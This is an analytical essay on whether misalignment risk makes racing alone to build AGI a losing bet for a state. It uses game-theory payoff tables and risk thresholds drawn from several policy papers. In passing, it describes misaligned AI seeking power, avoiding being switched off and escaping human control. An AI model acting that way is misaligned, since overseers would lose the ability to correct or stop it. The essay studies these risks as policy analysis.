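# Whether misalignment risk makes winning an AGI race alone a losing bet

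## What is a state betting on when it tries to win the AGI race alone?

An AGI race is a competition to build artificial general intelligence first. Companies do most of the building, but strategists worry about the race between states, above all the United States and China. The first state to build AGI may gain great power over the others. It may also lose control of the AGI, in which case winning is worth nothing to anyone. A state that tries to win alone, by building AGI before its rivals and keeping the advantage to itself, is betting that gaining this power is likely enough, and good enough, to justify the risk of losing control.

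Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) distinguishes it from artificial superintelligence (ASI), which might be as far ahead of people as people are of fieldmice. AGI could lead to ASI quickly. AI that does AI research could help to build a better successor, which could then do the same, and researchers call this loop an intelligence explosion. Sceptics doubt that the loop would run so fast, or that its products would get through procurement and manufacturing quickly. Many experts now expect AGI within a decade, and a few think it is already here.

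An AI system is aligned when it acts as its designers or users intend, and misaligned when it pursues goals they did not intend. Misalignment is a nuisance in a weak system but could be much worse in a very capable one, because gaining power and resources and avoiding being switched off help with almost any goal. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop such a system. IST's *Q&A* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, similarly defines it as models departing so far from their authorised limits that a human operator can no longer prevent or contain the results. The institute expects this would probably not happen overnight.

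The prize is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other areas large enough for "complete world domination". Even a state that doesn't want domination has reason to care about this advantage if it fears that someone else will gain it.

### Three ways a race can end

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reduces the results of a race to three. In a safe win, a state finishes first, keeps its system under control, and achieves supremacy. In a safe loss, the rival does so instead. The losing state survives and may even share in the new medicines and growth, but how bad its position is depends on how much the winner can do with its lead and how hostile it is. In a catastrophe, one or both sides hurry, safety fails, and the outcome is ruinous for all.

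That last outcome is unlike an ordinary weapons accident. A warhead that goes off in its silo kills people nearby, and the rival state carries on, perhaps with a small advantage. An uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten the developer and its rival alike, which is why Roussel and colleagues call loss of control a "public cost". A state that holds back therefore removes only the danger it would have added, and it stays exposed to whatever its rival builds.

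The bet also depends on how much there is to win or lose. Roussel and colleagues set the value of a safe win at 1 and allow the loss from ruin to exceed 1, because the end of a civilisation could outweigh any strategic gain. A model that left out this loss would treat ruin as no worse than living under the rival's supremacy. Some people do think the two are almost equally bad, and much of the disagreement about racing starts from this comparison.

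### The case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, oppose racing but give a fair reconstruction of the view. To race, on their definition, is to let the goal of reaching AGI before others drive one's decisions about AI. The view has four assumptions:

- AGI is technically feasible soon.
- A state that controls AGI while its competitors do not will have a decisive strategic advantage.
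- A state's security and prosperity depend heavily on who gets that advantage.
- Some other state is racing already, or is likely to.

If all four premises are true, slowing down looks like surrender. But under the second premise, the advantage goes to whoever *controls* AGI, and that may not be whoever builds it.

The best-known statement of the case is *The Free World Must Prevail* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), part of a June 2024 essay series by a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He drew a comparison with the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed Iraq's army, then the fourth-largest in the world, in a 100-hour ground war. Coalition deaths numbered 292, and he put Iraqi deaths at 20,000 to 50,000. He thought a lead of one to three years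 in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough in a fast intelligence explosion.

He expected the advantage to hold even against nuclear weapons, since better sensors could find submarines, tiny drones could sabotage launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors. This is probably the most contestable step in the essay. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could defeat such schemes and would be hard even for a superintelligence to overcome.

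Aschenbrenner acknowledged the danger of losing control, writing of "extreme safety risks" around an intelligence explosion, but he treated it as a further reason to get ahead. A country with a two-year lead could use six months of it to work on safety, while a country two months ahead would have no time to spare. He thought a treaty was fanciful. He argued that arms control worked in the 1980s because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so building some more in violation of a treaty gained a country little, whereas a few months gained by cheating on an AGI treaty could be decisive. He therefore proposed winning the lead first and then offering China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for rules against proliferation.

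Official bodies adopted the language of racing, though not all of the argument. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission monitors how trade with China affects American national security and reports to Congress. All twelve members approved its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), whose first recommendation was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies the "DX" rating that marks a national priority. Both steps concerned speed and scale, although the Commission defined AGI as surpassing the best human minds at every task, which is the property that makes control doubtful.

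The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) has "Winning the Race" on its cover and calls it imperative that America win this race as it won the space race. It says that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and reap the economic and military benefits. Unlike the space race, this is a contest for market share and influence, in which a country can succeed to varying degrees. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the word "race" only for contests with a definite finish, so they don't count competition over GDP as a race, and it is hard to say where the finish would be in the contest the plan describes.

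The White House also conceded that the inner workings of frontier AI (the most advanced systems) are "poorly understood", and that this makes their behaviour hard to predict. It proposed a research programme on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and control methods, on the grounds that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. In the plan, the White House thus treated the control problem as an obstacle to using AI fully, not as a reason to slow down. Donald Trump was still proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in 2026.

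Critics argue that the case for racing fails on its advocates' own premises. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. They conclude that a race would raise the risks of great-power war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy, so rational states should prefer mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further, arguing that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's. They also doubt that winning would bring the expected advantage, because a modest lead may not confer dominance, spies can steal a finished model, and a frightened rival can sabotage or bomb a data centre.

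### Four payoffs and four games

Game theory offers a way to say exactly where the two camps differ. Suppose that each of two states has two choices, to race or to hold back. To race is to develop fast and do less safety work. Holding back can mean slowing down or stopping, depending on the author: Roussel and colleagues have in mind a complete, temporary halt, while for Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum it is enough that a state does not put speed first. Two choices each make four situations, and a state's payoff in each has a customary letter:

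- T (temptation): it races while the rival holds back.
- R (reward): both hold back.
- P (punishment): both race.
- S (the sucker's payoff): it holds back while the rival races.

Each letter stands for an expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. T is mostly the value of a safe win, reduced to account for the risk that the state's own rushed system escapes control. S is mostly the value of a safe loss, reduced for the risk that the rival's system escapes. P averages over winning, losing and ruin. R involves no rushed system, though it may still be dangerous.

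The order of the four payoffs determines which game the states are in. In the tables below, each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second. For most purposes, only the ranking of the numbers matters.

In a prisoner's dilemma, T beats R and P beats S. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use these numbers for the race as its advocates see it:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
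| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whether B holds back (4 against 3) or races (2 against 0). The same is true for B, so both race and each gets 2, although each would have gotten 3 if both had held back. Promises do not help much in this game, because each side gains by breaking its promise whether or not the other keeps its own.

In an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma, R beats T but P still beats S. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates it like this:

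| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A wants to do whatever B does. The game has two stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria, in which neither state can do better by changing only its own choice. In one both hold back, and in the other both race. The first is better for everyone, but a nervous state may still race, because racing guarantees it at least 1 and holding back could leave it with 0. Katzke and Futerman believe the superpowers are in this game.

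Chicken takes its name from the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. T beats R, but S beats P, because a collision is worse than backing down. Clifton's numbers make the collision very bad:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | -1, 1 |
| A races | 1, -1 | -10, -10 |

Here each state wants to race only if the other yields. In the two simplest equilibria, one state races and the other yields, but the table doesn't determine which. Each state therefore has a reason to commit to racing early, visibly and irreversibly, and if both do so, both race. There is also an equilibrium in which each state chooses at random. With these numbers, each races with a probability of one in ten, so the probability that both race is one in a hundred.

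In harmony, R beats T and S beats P. These numbers are only an illustration:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| A races | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Holding back is best whatever the rival does, so no treaty is necessary. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests AI models in these kinds of situations, uses the label "No Conflict" for a game with one obvious choice.

### The two comparisons

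Two questions are enough to tell the four games apart. Would a state race if its rival held back? That is T against R. Would it race if its rival raced? That is P against S. Clifton calls the difference T − R "greed" and the difference P − S "fear", and the tables above give these values:

| Game | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | What a state does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 2 | Races regardless |
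| Assurance game | -1 | 1 | Does what it expects the rival to do |
| Chicken | 1 | -9 | Does the opposite of what it expects the rival to do |
| Harmony | -1 | -1 | Holds back regardless |

The case for racing involves both motives, the hope of American dominance (greed in this technical sense) and the dread of Chinese dominance (fear). An argument that removes one motive may leave the other in place.

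The comparisons show what each state will do, but R must also exceed P for both states to end up worse off than if both had been safe. In a single round of the race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. As in a prisoner's dilemma, unsafe development has the higher payoff whatever the other player does, but here the players also do better when both are unsafe than when both are safe. Theorists call this deadlock, and neither player has any reason to want a treaty. If unsafe play builds up a risk of disaster over the whole race, and that risk can exceed about 13 per cent, two safe players do better in total than two unsafe ones, even though the unsafe move still has the higher payoff in each round.

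The tables also use the same payoffs for both states. The United States and China are not alike, so each has its own four payoffs, and racing may make sense for one but not the other. Roussel and colleagues find conditions under which the leading state prefers to pause, while the trailing state races because it sees a chance to overtake.

Misalignment risk lowers T, because its own system may ruin a state that races alone, but it has no comparable effect on R. Its effect on the comparison between P and S is less clear, because a state whose rival is racing may be ruined whether or not it joins in.

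## How large must the risk be before winning alone is worse than mutual restraint?

A state certain to lose control of its AGI would do better not to build one, but few governments would give up a decisive advantage because of a one-in-a-billion risk. At some level of risk between these extremes, T, the payoff from racing while the rival holds back, falls below R, the payoff when both hold back. A different threshold applies when the rival is already racing.

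### If restraint means that nobody builds

In the simplest case, mutual restraint means that neither state builds AGI and life goes on as before. Give this outcome a value of 0. Let V be the value of winning alone with a controllable system, D the cost of losing control, and p the chance that a system built in a race escapes control. A state that races alone gains V with probability 1 − p and loses D with probability p:

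T = (1 − p)V − pD

Racing alone is worse than mutual restraint when T is below 0, which happens when

p > V / (V + D)

A philosophy teacher's essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, derives this threshold. It depends only on how bad ruin is compared with how good victory is:

| Cost of losing control | Racing alone is a losing bet once p exceeds |
|---|---|
| D = V | 50% |
| D = 9V | 10% |
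| D = 99V | 1% |

If ruin is nine times as bad as victory is good, a state should race alone only if it thinks it is more than nine times as likely to keep control as to lose it.

The essay treats the ratio of nine as conservative, since losing control probably means extinction, and finds 99 plausible. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, which is about enough to make winning alone worse than restraint even at the lower ratio. But the ratio is a value judgement that no measurement supports, and the answer depends heavily on it. Two people who agree on p can disagree completely about racing if one thinks ruin is nine times as bad as victory is good and the other thinks it is about as bad. Investment affects the answer less. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the first state to deploy AGI much the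 same payoff but subtracts its investment, I, which lowers the threshold to (V − I)/(V + D).

The formula doesn't include the harm of losing to the rival or the chance of winning a close race, because it assumes the rival is holding back. Much of the case for racing is about losing, so it doesn't apply here. Hunter Ash, an advocate of racing quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues that mutual restraint cannot hold unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%", since the other side could build an aligned AGI in secret and switch it on. In this model, 50% is the right threshold only if D equals V. A secret project would affect S, the payoff of a state that holds back while its rival races. The possibility of such a project is a good reason to doubt that restraint is mutual, but it doesn't make racing alone more attractive when the rival really is holding back.

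An example from Katzke and Futerman shows how much the decision to build can depend on the fear of losing. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling it. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than ruin. A government that puts survival first will build, because a 10% chance of the worst outcome is better than a 20% chance. But if China has verifiably stopped, the 20% falls to zero, and the same government should hold back even though its doubts about its own system haven't changed.

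The fact that people are racing also doesn't show that racing is worthwhile. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares the competitors to cities that are each dragging a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies can get one. The horses may contain treasure or enemy soldiers. The other cities' haste isn't evidence of which, so a city that copies them may be putting great effort into letting enemy soldiers in.

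### If restraint means building more slowly

Most proposals for restraint are less drastic than a ban. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), researchers at the American policy institute RAND, model a choice between two speeds in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their basic model, two countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and a faster one that takes resources away from reducing risk. In the model, exactly one country always develops AGI.

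The country that reaches AGI first receives A. The other receives B, which is smaller but still positive because it can adopt the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still finishes first with probability x, which is less than 50%. If either accelerates, both suffer an expected harm c, which covers loss of control, the misuse of AGI to make weapons, and the danger of war between great powers.

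With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the four payoffs are:

| Situation | Expected payoff | With these numbers |
|---|---|---|
| R: both hold back | 0.5A + 0.5B | 6 |
| T: races alone | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 8 − c |
| P: both race | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 6 − c |
| S: holds back alone | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 4 − c |

Subtracting R from T gives (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c. The first term is the speed gain, g. Racing alone raises a country's chance of finishing first by 0.5 − x, and finishing first instead of second is worth A − B. Here g = 0.25 × 8 = 2.

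If c is 1, racing alone yields 7 and mutual restraint yields 6, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 3, racing alone yields only 5, so they are in an assurance game. In both cases, mutual racing (P) is better for a country than holding back while its rival races (S), because the country bears c whether or not it joins a race that its rival has started.

A cost of just over 2 is thus enough to make racing alone a bad bet, even though the prize is 10. A country that holds back still has an even chance of getting A, and gets B otherwise, so it gives up only the better odds that racing alone would bring.

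The threshold depends heavily on what restraint means. Suppose that ruin is a loss of 90, nine times the prize. If restraint means that nobody builds, racing alone is better as long as p, the probability of ruin, is below 10%. If restraint means building slowly, which is worth 6, racing alone is better only if 8(1 − p) − 90p is greater than 6, which requires p to be below about 2%.

The 2% threshold assumes that slow AGI is safe. Abraham and colleagues describe the baseline kind as less risky, but their calculation leaves out the remaining risk. If slow building had a 5% chance of ending in ruin, racing alone would be the better choice until p reached about 7%. In both cases, racing alone becomes the worse choice once the hurried system is about two percentage points more dangerous than the careful one. So a government could believe that AGI is very dangerous and still rationally race, if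 it also believed that going slowly would hardly make it safer. Much of the disagreement over a slowdown is about how much safer it would make AGI.

If both countries merely slow down, the rival may still finish first, so the fear of losing affects the comparison in a way it wouldn't if both stopped. The worse losing would be, the more a country gains from speed. Abraham and colleagues keep B positive, but an American strategist who thinks Chinese supremacy would be a disaster might set it at −10. Then g rises from 2 to 5, and racing alone is better than a mutual slowdown up to a risk of about 5% (again assuming that slow AGI is safe). A credible promise to share the benefits would instead raise B, and with B at 8, g is only 0.5.

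We cannot tell from the model which game the United States and China are in, because the paper estimates neither c nor g. The paper also lists ways in which g could be smaller than it looks. If latecomers can copy the leader cheaply, B might exceed A, which would make hurrying pointless. Small accidents caused by haste might provoke a public backlash that stalls the leading country. And if hurrying raised a country's chance of finishing first from 50% to only 60%, instead of to 75%, g in the example would fall from 2 to 0.8. Conversely, c would be zero if speed had no effect on risk.

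### Why a bigger prize may bring a bigger danger

An advocate of racing could accept this arithmetic and reply that V is enormous and p is modest. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts the usual case for racing can't consistently claim both. In what they call an internal critique, they ask what else must be true if superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage.

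The system would have to be able to defeat any army in the world, including nuclear forces, so it could also overwhelm the state that built it. This capability therefore makes both V and D large.

The advantage would also have to arrive suddenly. If AI improved gradually, other states could keep up with projects of their own, or see what was coming and interfere. To be decisive, the winning system must beat today's armies, every other advanced AI system of its time, and any coalition of those systems. That suggests a very fast leap in capability, probably through an intelligence explosion. Methods that control one system may fail on a system many times more capable, and a leap this fast would leave researchers the least time to find new ones. The pressure of the race would also push money and people out of control research. Assuming a sudden leap therefore raises p as well as V.

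Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, so their argument indicates the direction of the effect but not its size. Their argument about p is the more robust part. It could fail if a state built up a decisive lead gradually, but they think this is unlikely because rivals would notice and the knowledge would spread. It would also be weaker if the leader used its lead to pause and work on safety, as Aschenbrenner proposed.

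A larger D lowers the threshold, V/(V + D), only if D grows by a larger proportion than V. If both double, the threshold doesn't change. To argue that D is large relative to V, Katzke and Futerman rely on their premise that states put survival first. Such a state wants dominance mainly to keep others from having it. If its rival has stopped building, dominance adds little to the state's security, so V is small, but an uncontrolled superintelligence still threatens everything the state has, so D is large. In their illustrative table, each state gets 10 from mutual restraint and no more than 2 from any other outcome. This seems right for a state that is racing out of fear, but the argument doesn't cover a state that wants to rule the world for its own sake.

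Besides loss of control, the racing state risks an attack by a frightened rival. Even if it avoids both, the few people in charge of the project will have the same decisive advantage over their own country as over foreign ones. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a short version of the same argument, warns that one corrupt official, a coup or a sophisticated hack could then turn the United States into an autocracy. People who want America to win because it is a democracy have particular reason to worry about this. A state with a 90% chance of avoiding each of the three dangers would avoid all of them only 73% of the time. Not every failure would be as bad as D, but each would lose the state at least part of V.

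### Revising the payoffs one at a time

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the assurance game by another route. They begin with the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing have in mind and then change one payoff at a time:

| Stage | R | T | P | S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The race as its advocates see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
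| After doubting the prize | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | T and R are equal |
| After adding the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Assurance game |

The first change lowers P. Besides a takeover by misaligned AGI, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list four catastrophes that a race makes more likely:

- Someone uses an aligned AGI to seize power.
- A frightened state starts a preventive war.
- A series of smaller shocks adds up to social collapse.
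- People hand over more and more decisions to AI until they no longer control their own institutions.

Solving alignment would remove only the risk of takeover, and a race makes alignment harder to solve. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems before the next one replaces it.

It is odd that these dangers lower P but not T, because a state that races alone still hurries and runs most of the same risks. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had counted those risks in T too, T might have fallen to R or below at the first step.

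They lower T at the next step, mainly because of their doubts about dominance. AI might improve through many levels, none of them decisive alone. A state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Loss of control is another reason for doubt, because an intelligence explosion is both the most likely source of a big lead and the most likely time for every human government to lose control. In the earlier formula, these doubts reduce V. If ruin is nine times as bad as victory is good, and a controlled AGI has only an even chance of bringing victory, the threshold falls from 10% to about 5%.

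The last change raises R from 3 to 5, because cooperating states could do safety research together and would be less likely to go to war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also see some merit in deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead, though they are unsure whether it would be wise.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that their numbers only rank the outcomes, so the conclusion is more fragile than the gap between 5 and 3 suggests. T and R are equal before the last step, so someone who thinks dominance is a little more likely, or cooperation a little less fruitful, could rank T above R again. A government also can't use a ranking to decide how much risk is too much. It would need some estimate of how bad ruin is, which they deliberately leave out. They note in a footnote that human extinction may be substantially worse than domination by a rival,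 and that counting this would strengthen the case against racing.

### What if victory is as good as ruin is bad?

The 10% and 1% thresholds assume that D is many times V. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that V could be larger than D, because the winner might get to use the resources of a large part of the universe as it sees fit. If V were nine times D, racing alone would be worthwhile up to a risk of 90%.

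One way to judge such figures is to restate them as gambles. If V equals D, a safe country whose rival has verifiably stopped should accept a 49% chance of destruction in return for a 51% chance of supremacy. It is hard to imagine a government defending that choice in public. Even if D is 9V, the country should accept any risk below 10%. Anyone who also finds that reckless must believe that D is more than 9V.

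At the opposite extreme, the physicist Arthur Compton thought it better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run any chance of ending mankind. Some scientists had feared that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. For anyone who agrees with Compton, D is so large that the threshold is practically zero. He was prepared to lose to the enemy, which is a much stronger view than the case for mutual restraint requires. Katzke and Futerman quote his remark but do not rely on it.

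### What if holding back is dangerous too?

Giving mutual restraint a value of 0 ignores the dangers of a world without AGI. Suppose some other disaster, such as an engineered pandemic, has a chance r of ruining the state under mutual restraint, and that a controlled AGI would prevent it. The threshold then rises to (V + rD)/(V + D). With D = 9V and r = 5%, it goes from 10% to 14.5%.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this argument much further. About 170,000 people die every day, and he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. In his simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, which has probability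 p, everyone dies at once. Launching it now therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%.

This is the same threshold as before, V/(V + D), with different values. Success adds 1,360 years to the average life and failure takes away 40, so the acceptable risk is 1,360/1,400, or about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the acceptable risk would fall to 33%.

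Even if all of that is right, it gives little reason to win alone, because a cure for ageing would save as many lives if it came from a joint project or from a rival that shared it. The 97% also comes from a choice between launching now and never launching. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting while safety research improves people's chances, waiting is often best, though usually for less than ten years. He notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it, and allowing for this caution makes the best delay longer. Under many sets of assumptions, he favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

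Bostrom makes a strong argument against a permanent ban, but a much weaker one against going slower, and his figures can even support a mutual slowdown. At 170,000 deaths a day, a year's delay would lose about 62 million lives, or roughly three-quarters of one per cent of the world's population. On a simple count of lives, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance that everyone dies by more than three-quarters of a percentage point.

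Bostrom counts only people alive now. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that this leaves out future generations, whose loss would make D far larger, and that Bostrom never asks whether people would consent to the gamble. His guess, which isn't based on a survey, is that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000. But a government that answers to voters has to care about the risks they will actually accept, even if taking a larger risk would raise life expectancy.

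### Whose victory and whose ruin?

V and D have so far measured the country's stakes, but a few people make the decision, and their stakes may be different. Suppose that for the country ruin is nine times as bad as victory is good, while its leader, who thinks mostly of personal power, considers victory as good as death is bad. The country's threshold is then 10% and the leader's is 50%. At a risk of 20%, racing alone is worth −V to the country, but to the leader it is worth 60% as much as certain victory.

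Some arguments against racing become arguments for it when the leader's interests replace the country's. Katzke and Futerman count the concentration of power at home as a danger, because whoever controls a superintelligence could ignore Congress, the courts and the army. That would harm citizens but may appeal to the people who would hold the power. The leader's age could also matter. Bostrom observes that old people have more to gain from an early launch, since they are less likely to live through a delay. In his simplest comparison, someone with ten years left to live would be justified in accepting a risk of more than 99%.

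A leader like this might race alone even though the country would be better off if both sides held back. The threshold is calculated the same way, but from the leader's values instead of the country's. The need for other people's help may restrain such a leader. Engineers, officers and legislators would share fully in the ruin but get little of the power, so the risk they should be willing to take is much closer to the country's threshold than to the leader's.

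## Does the risk hold a state back if its rival is already racing?

If a state's rival is already racing, mutual restraint is no longer possible, and the state can only join the race (P) or hold back alone (S). Advocates of racing think it should clearly join, because the rival's system could ruin everyone whether or not the state builds its own. Holding back would therefore give up the chance to win without removing the danger. If they are right, no level of risk justifies holding back once a rival has started.

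### How the cost of ruin cancels out

The finance researcher David Tan turns this argument into a model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In the model, two states are working on AGI, and either can deploy it at any time. The game ends when one state deploys, which makes it the leader and the other the follower. Safety research makes the system more likely to stay under control, but each extra year helps less than the one before.

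As before, V is the prize, D the cost of ruin and p the chance that the system escapes control. Let I be the leader's investment and f the follower's share of the prize if all goes well. The payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − p)(1 − f)V − pD − I

Follower: (1 − p)fV − pD

The expected cost of ruin, pD, appears in both lines, because an escaped system harms the follower as much as the leader. Subtracting one line from the other removes it:

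Leader − follower = (1 − p)(1 − 2f)V − I

So if the follower's share is less than half, a state does better by deploying first than by letting its rival do so whenever V exceeds I / [(1 − p)(1 − 2f)]. Tan calls this the preemption threshold, and it doesn't contain D.

His second threshold, the survival threshold, is the prize V above which the leader's payoff is positive, so that deploying is worthwhile in itself. It equals (I + pD) / [(1 − p)(1 − f)], which does depend on D.

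Suppose the chance of keeping control is 0.5, the investment is 1, ruin means a loss of 100 for each state, and the loser gets nothing if control holds. Deploying is better than letting the rival deploy if the prize is worth more than 1/0.5 = 2, the preemption threshold. It is better than nobody deploying only if the prize is worth more than (1 + 50)/0.5 = 102, the survival threshold. If the prize is worth 50, the leader can expect 25 − 50 − 1 = −26 and the follower −50, so a state does 24 better by deploying than by letting its rival deploy. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because states in it race even though each would be better off if nobody deployed.

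If the harm from ruin, D, rises from 100 to 1,000, the preemption threshold stays at 2 and the survival threshold rises to 1,002. In this model, a worse catastrophe doesn't deter any state from racing, and it widens the range of prizes for which states race against their own interests. Adding more countries doesn't change this, because every country's payoff includes D.

The probability of ruin, p, cancels less completely than the damage, D, because a leader that loses control also loses the prize. A higher p therefore makes being first less attractive. If the chance of keeping control were only 1%, the preemption threshold would rise from 2 to 100. The cancellation also holds only if the two states' systems are equally risky. A state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has another reason to deploy first, which grows stronger as D rises.

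### The contrast with nuclear weapons

Nuclear deterrence works the opposite way, because a more terrible war makes each side more cautious. Tan compares the two cases by letting p be the chance that a first strike fails to disarm the enemy and so brings retaliation. A state that waits gets 0, because the peace continues. A first strike is worthwhile only if V is greater than (I + pD)/(1 − p). With the same numbers as before, this threshold is 102, and it rises to 910 if the strike has only a 10% chance of success.

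In a shorter version of the argument written for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan observes that nobody would normally build a product with a 50% chance of exploding. He thinks Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe, but that each is more afraid of the other getting it first.

Part of the contrast comes from different assumptions about the rival. The waiting state gets 0 in the nuclear case because its rival doesn't strike, and −50 in the AGI case because its rival deploys. A government certain of an imminent nuclear attack might also do better by striking first, if it could destroy some of the missiles on the ground. The more fundamental difference is that a nuclear state can expect its rival to wait because it can threaten to retaliate, while a state that holds back from AGI has no comparable threat unless it is prepared to sabotage or attack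 the rival's project.

### Why this does not rule out an assurance game

In the RAND model of two development speeds, Abraham and colleagues found that a large enough risk makes mutual restraint stable. Tan found that a race continues no matter how bad ruin would be. He attributes the difference to timing: the countries in the RAND model choose before a race begins, while the states in his model are already racing and take the rival's acceleration as given.

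The two results are compatible because they concern different comparisons. In the RAND example, joining a rival's race is better by 2 than holding back alone, whether c is 3 or 300, because c cancels out here too. c matters only in the comparison between T and R.

Tan's model also contains an assurance game. To see this, let R be 0, the payoff if nobody deploys, and suppose that each state has an even chance of being the leader if both race. With the other numbers unchanged, the game depends on the size of the prize:

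| Prize (V) | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −50.5 | −50.25 | −50 | Harmony |
| 50 | 0 | −26 | −38 | −50 | Assurance game |
| 150 | 0 | 24 | −13 | −50 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 250 | 0 | 74 | 12 | −50 | Deadlock |

The suicide region, from 2 to 102, is exactly the range in which the states are in an assurance game. From 102 to 202, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Above 202, both do better by racing than they would if nobody built AGI. Tan's "social planner", who adds up both states' gains and losses, would also deploy above 202 but not below it.

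This makes some of his conclusions look too pessimistic. He expects voluntary pauses to fail because they don't change the payoffs. But in the suicide region the payoffs already favour a pause, as long as each side trusts the other to keep it. With a prize of 50, a state that expects its rival to wait gets 0 if it also waits and −26 if it deploys.

He also argues that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, would not slow the race by itself, because it would change only people's estimate of D. Suppose the prize is 150 and the disaster convinces both governments that the harm from ruin would be 200 instead of 100. T then falls from 24 to −26, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. The race might well continue, but neither side would gain from cheating on an agreement to end it, as it would have before.

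### If the cautious side might still win

In Tan's model, the follower never gets a chance to win, because its rival deploys as soon as the follower decides to wait. That may be realistic for the last days of a very close race, but it is less convincing for the years before. In the RAND model, the slower, more careful country does finish first a quarter of the time, but this doesn't make anyone safer, because both countries still bear the cost c.

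In Roussel and colleagues' model, the danger depends on who wins. A racing state's system escapes control 15% of the time, and a cautious state's never does. A state that holds back while its rival races therefore reduces the danger, because it might still win.

If two equally capable states both race in a contest where the loser gets nothing, each has a 42.5% chance of a safe win, and the chance of ruin is 15%. In one of the paper's settings, a state that holds back alone lowers its chance of a safe win to about 18% and the chance of ruin to 12.3%. It gives up about 24 percentage points in its chance of a safe win to cut the chance of ruin by 2.7 points, which is worthwhile if ruin is at least 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good.

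If the rival were holding back too, a ratio of 1.6 would be enough. A rival that races therefore makes restraint much harder to justify, but not impossible, and the ratio of nine that earlier calculations used would be just sufficient. The answer depends heavily on how likely the cautious state is to win:

| Chance that the cautious state wins | Holding back is better if ruin is this many times as bad as a safe win is good |
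|---|---|
| 30% | 2.8 |
| 18% | 8.9 |
| 5% | 50 |
| 1% | 277 |

As the chance approaches zero, the required ratio grows without limit, and the result approaches Tan's.

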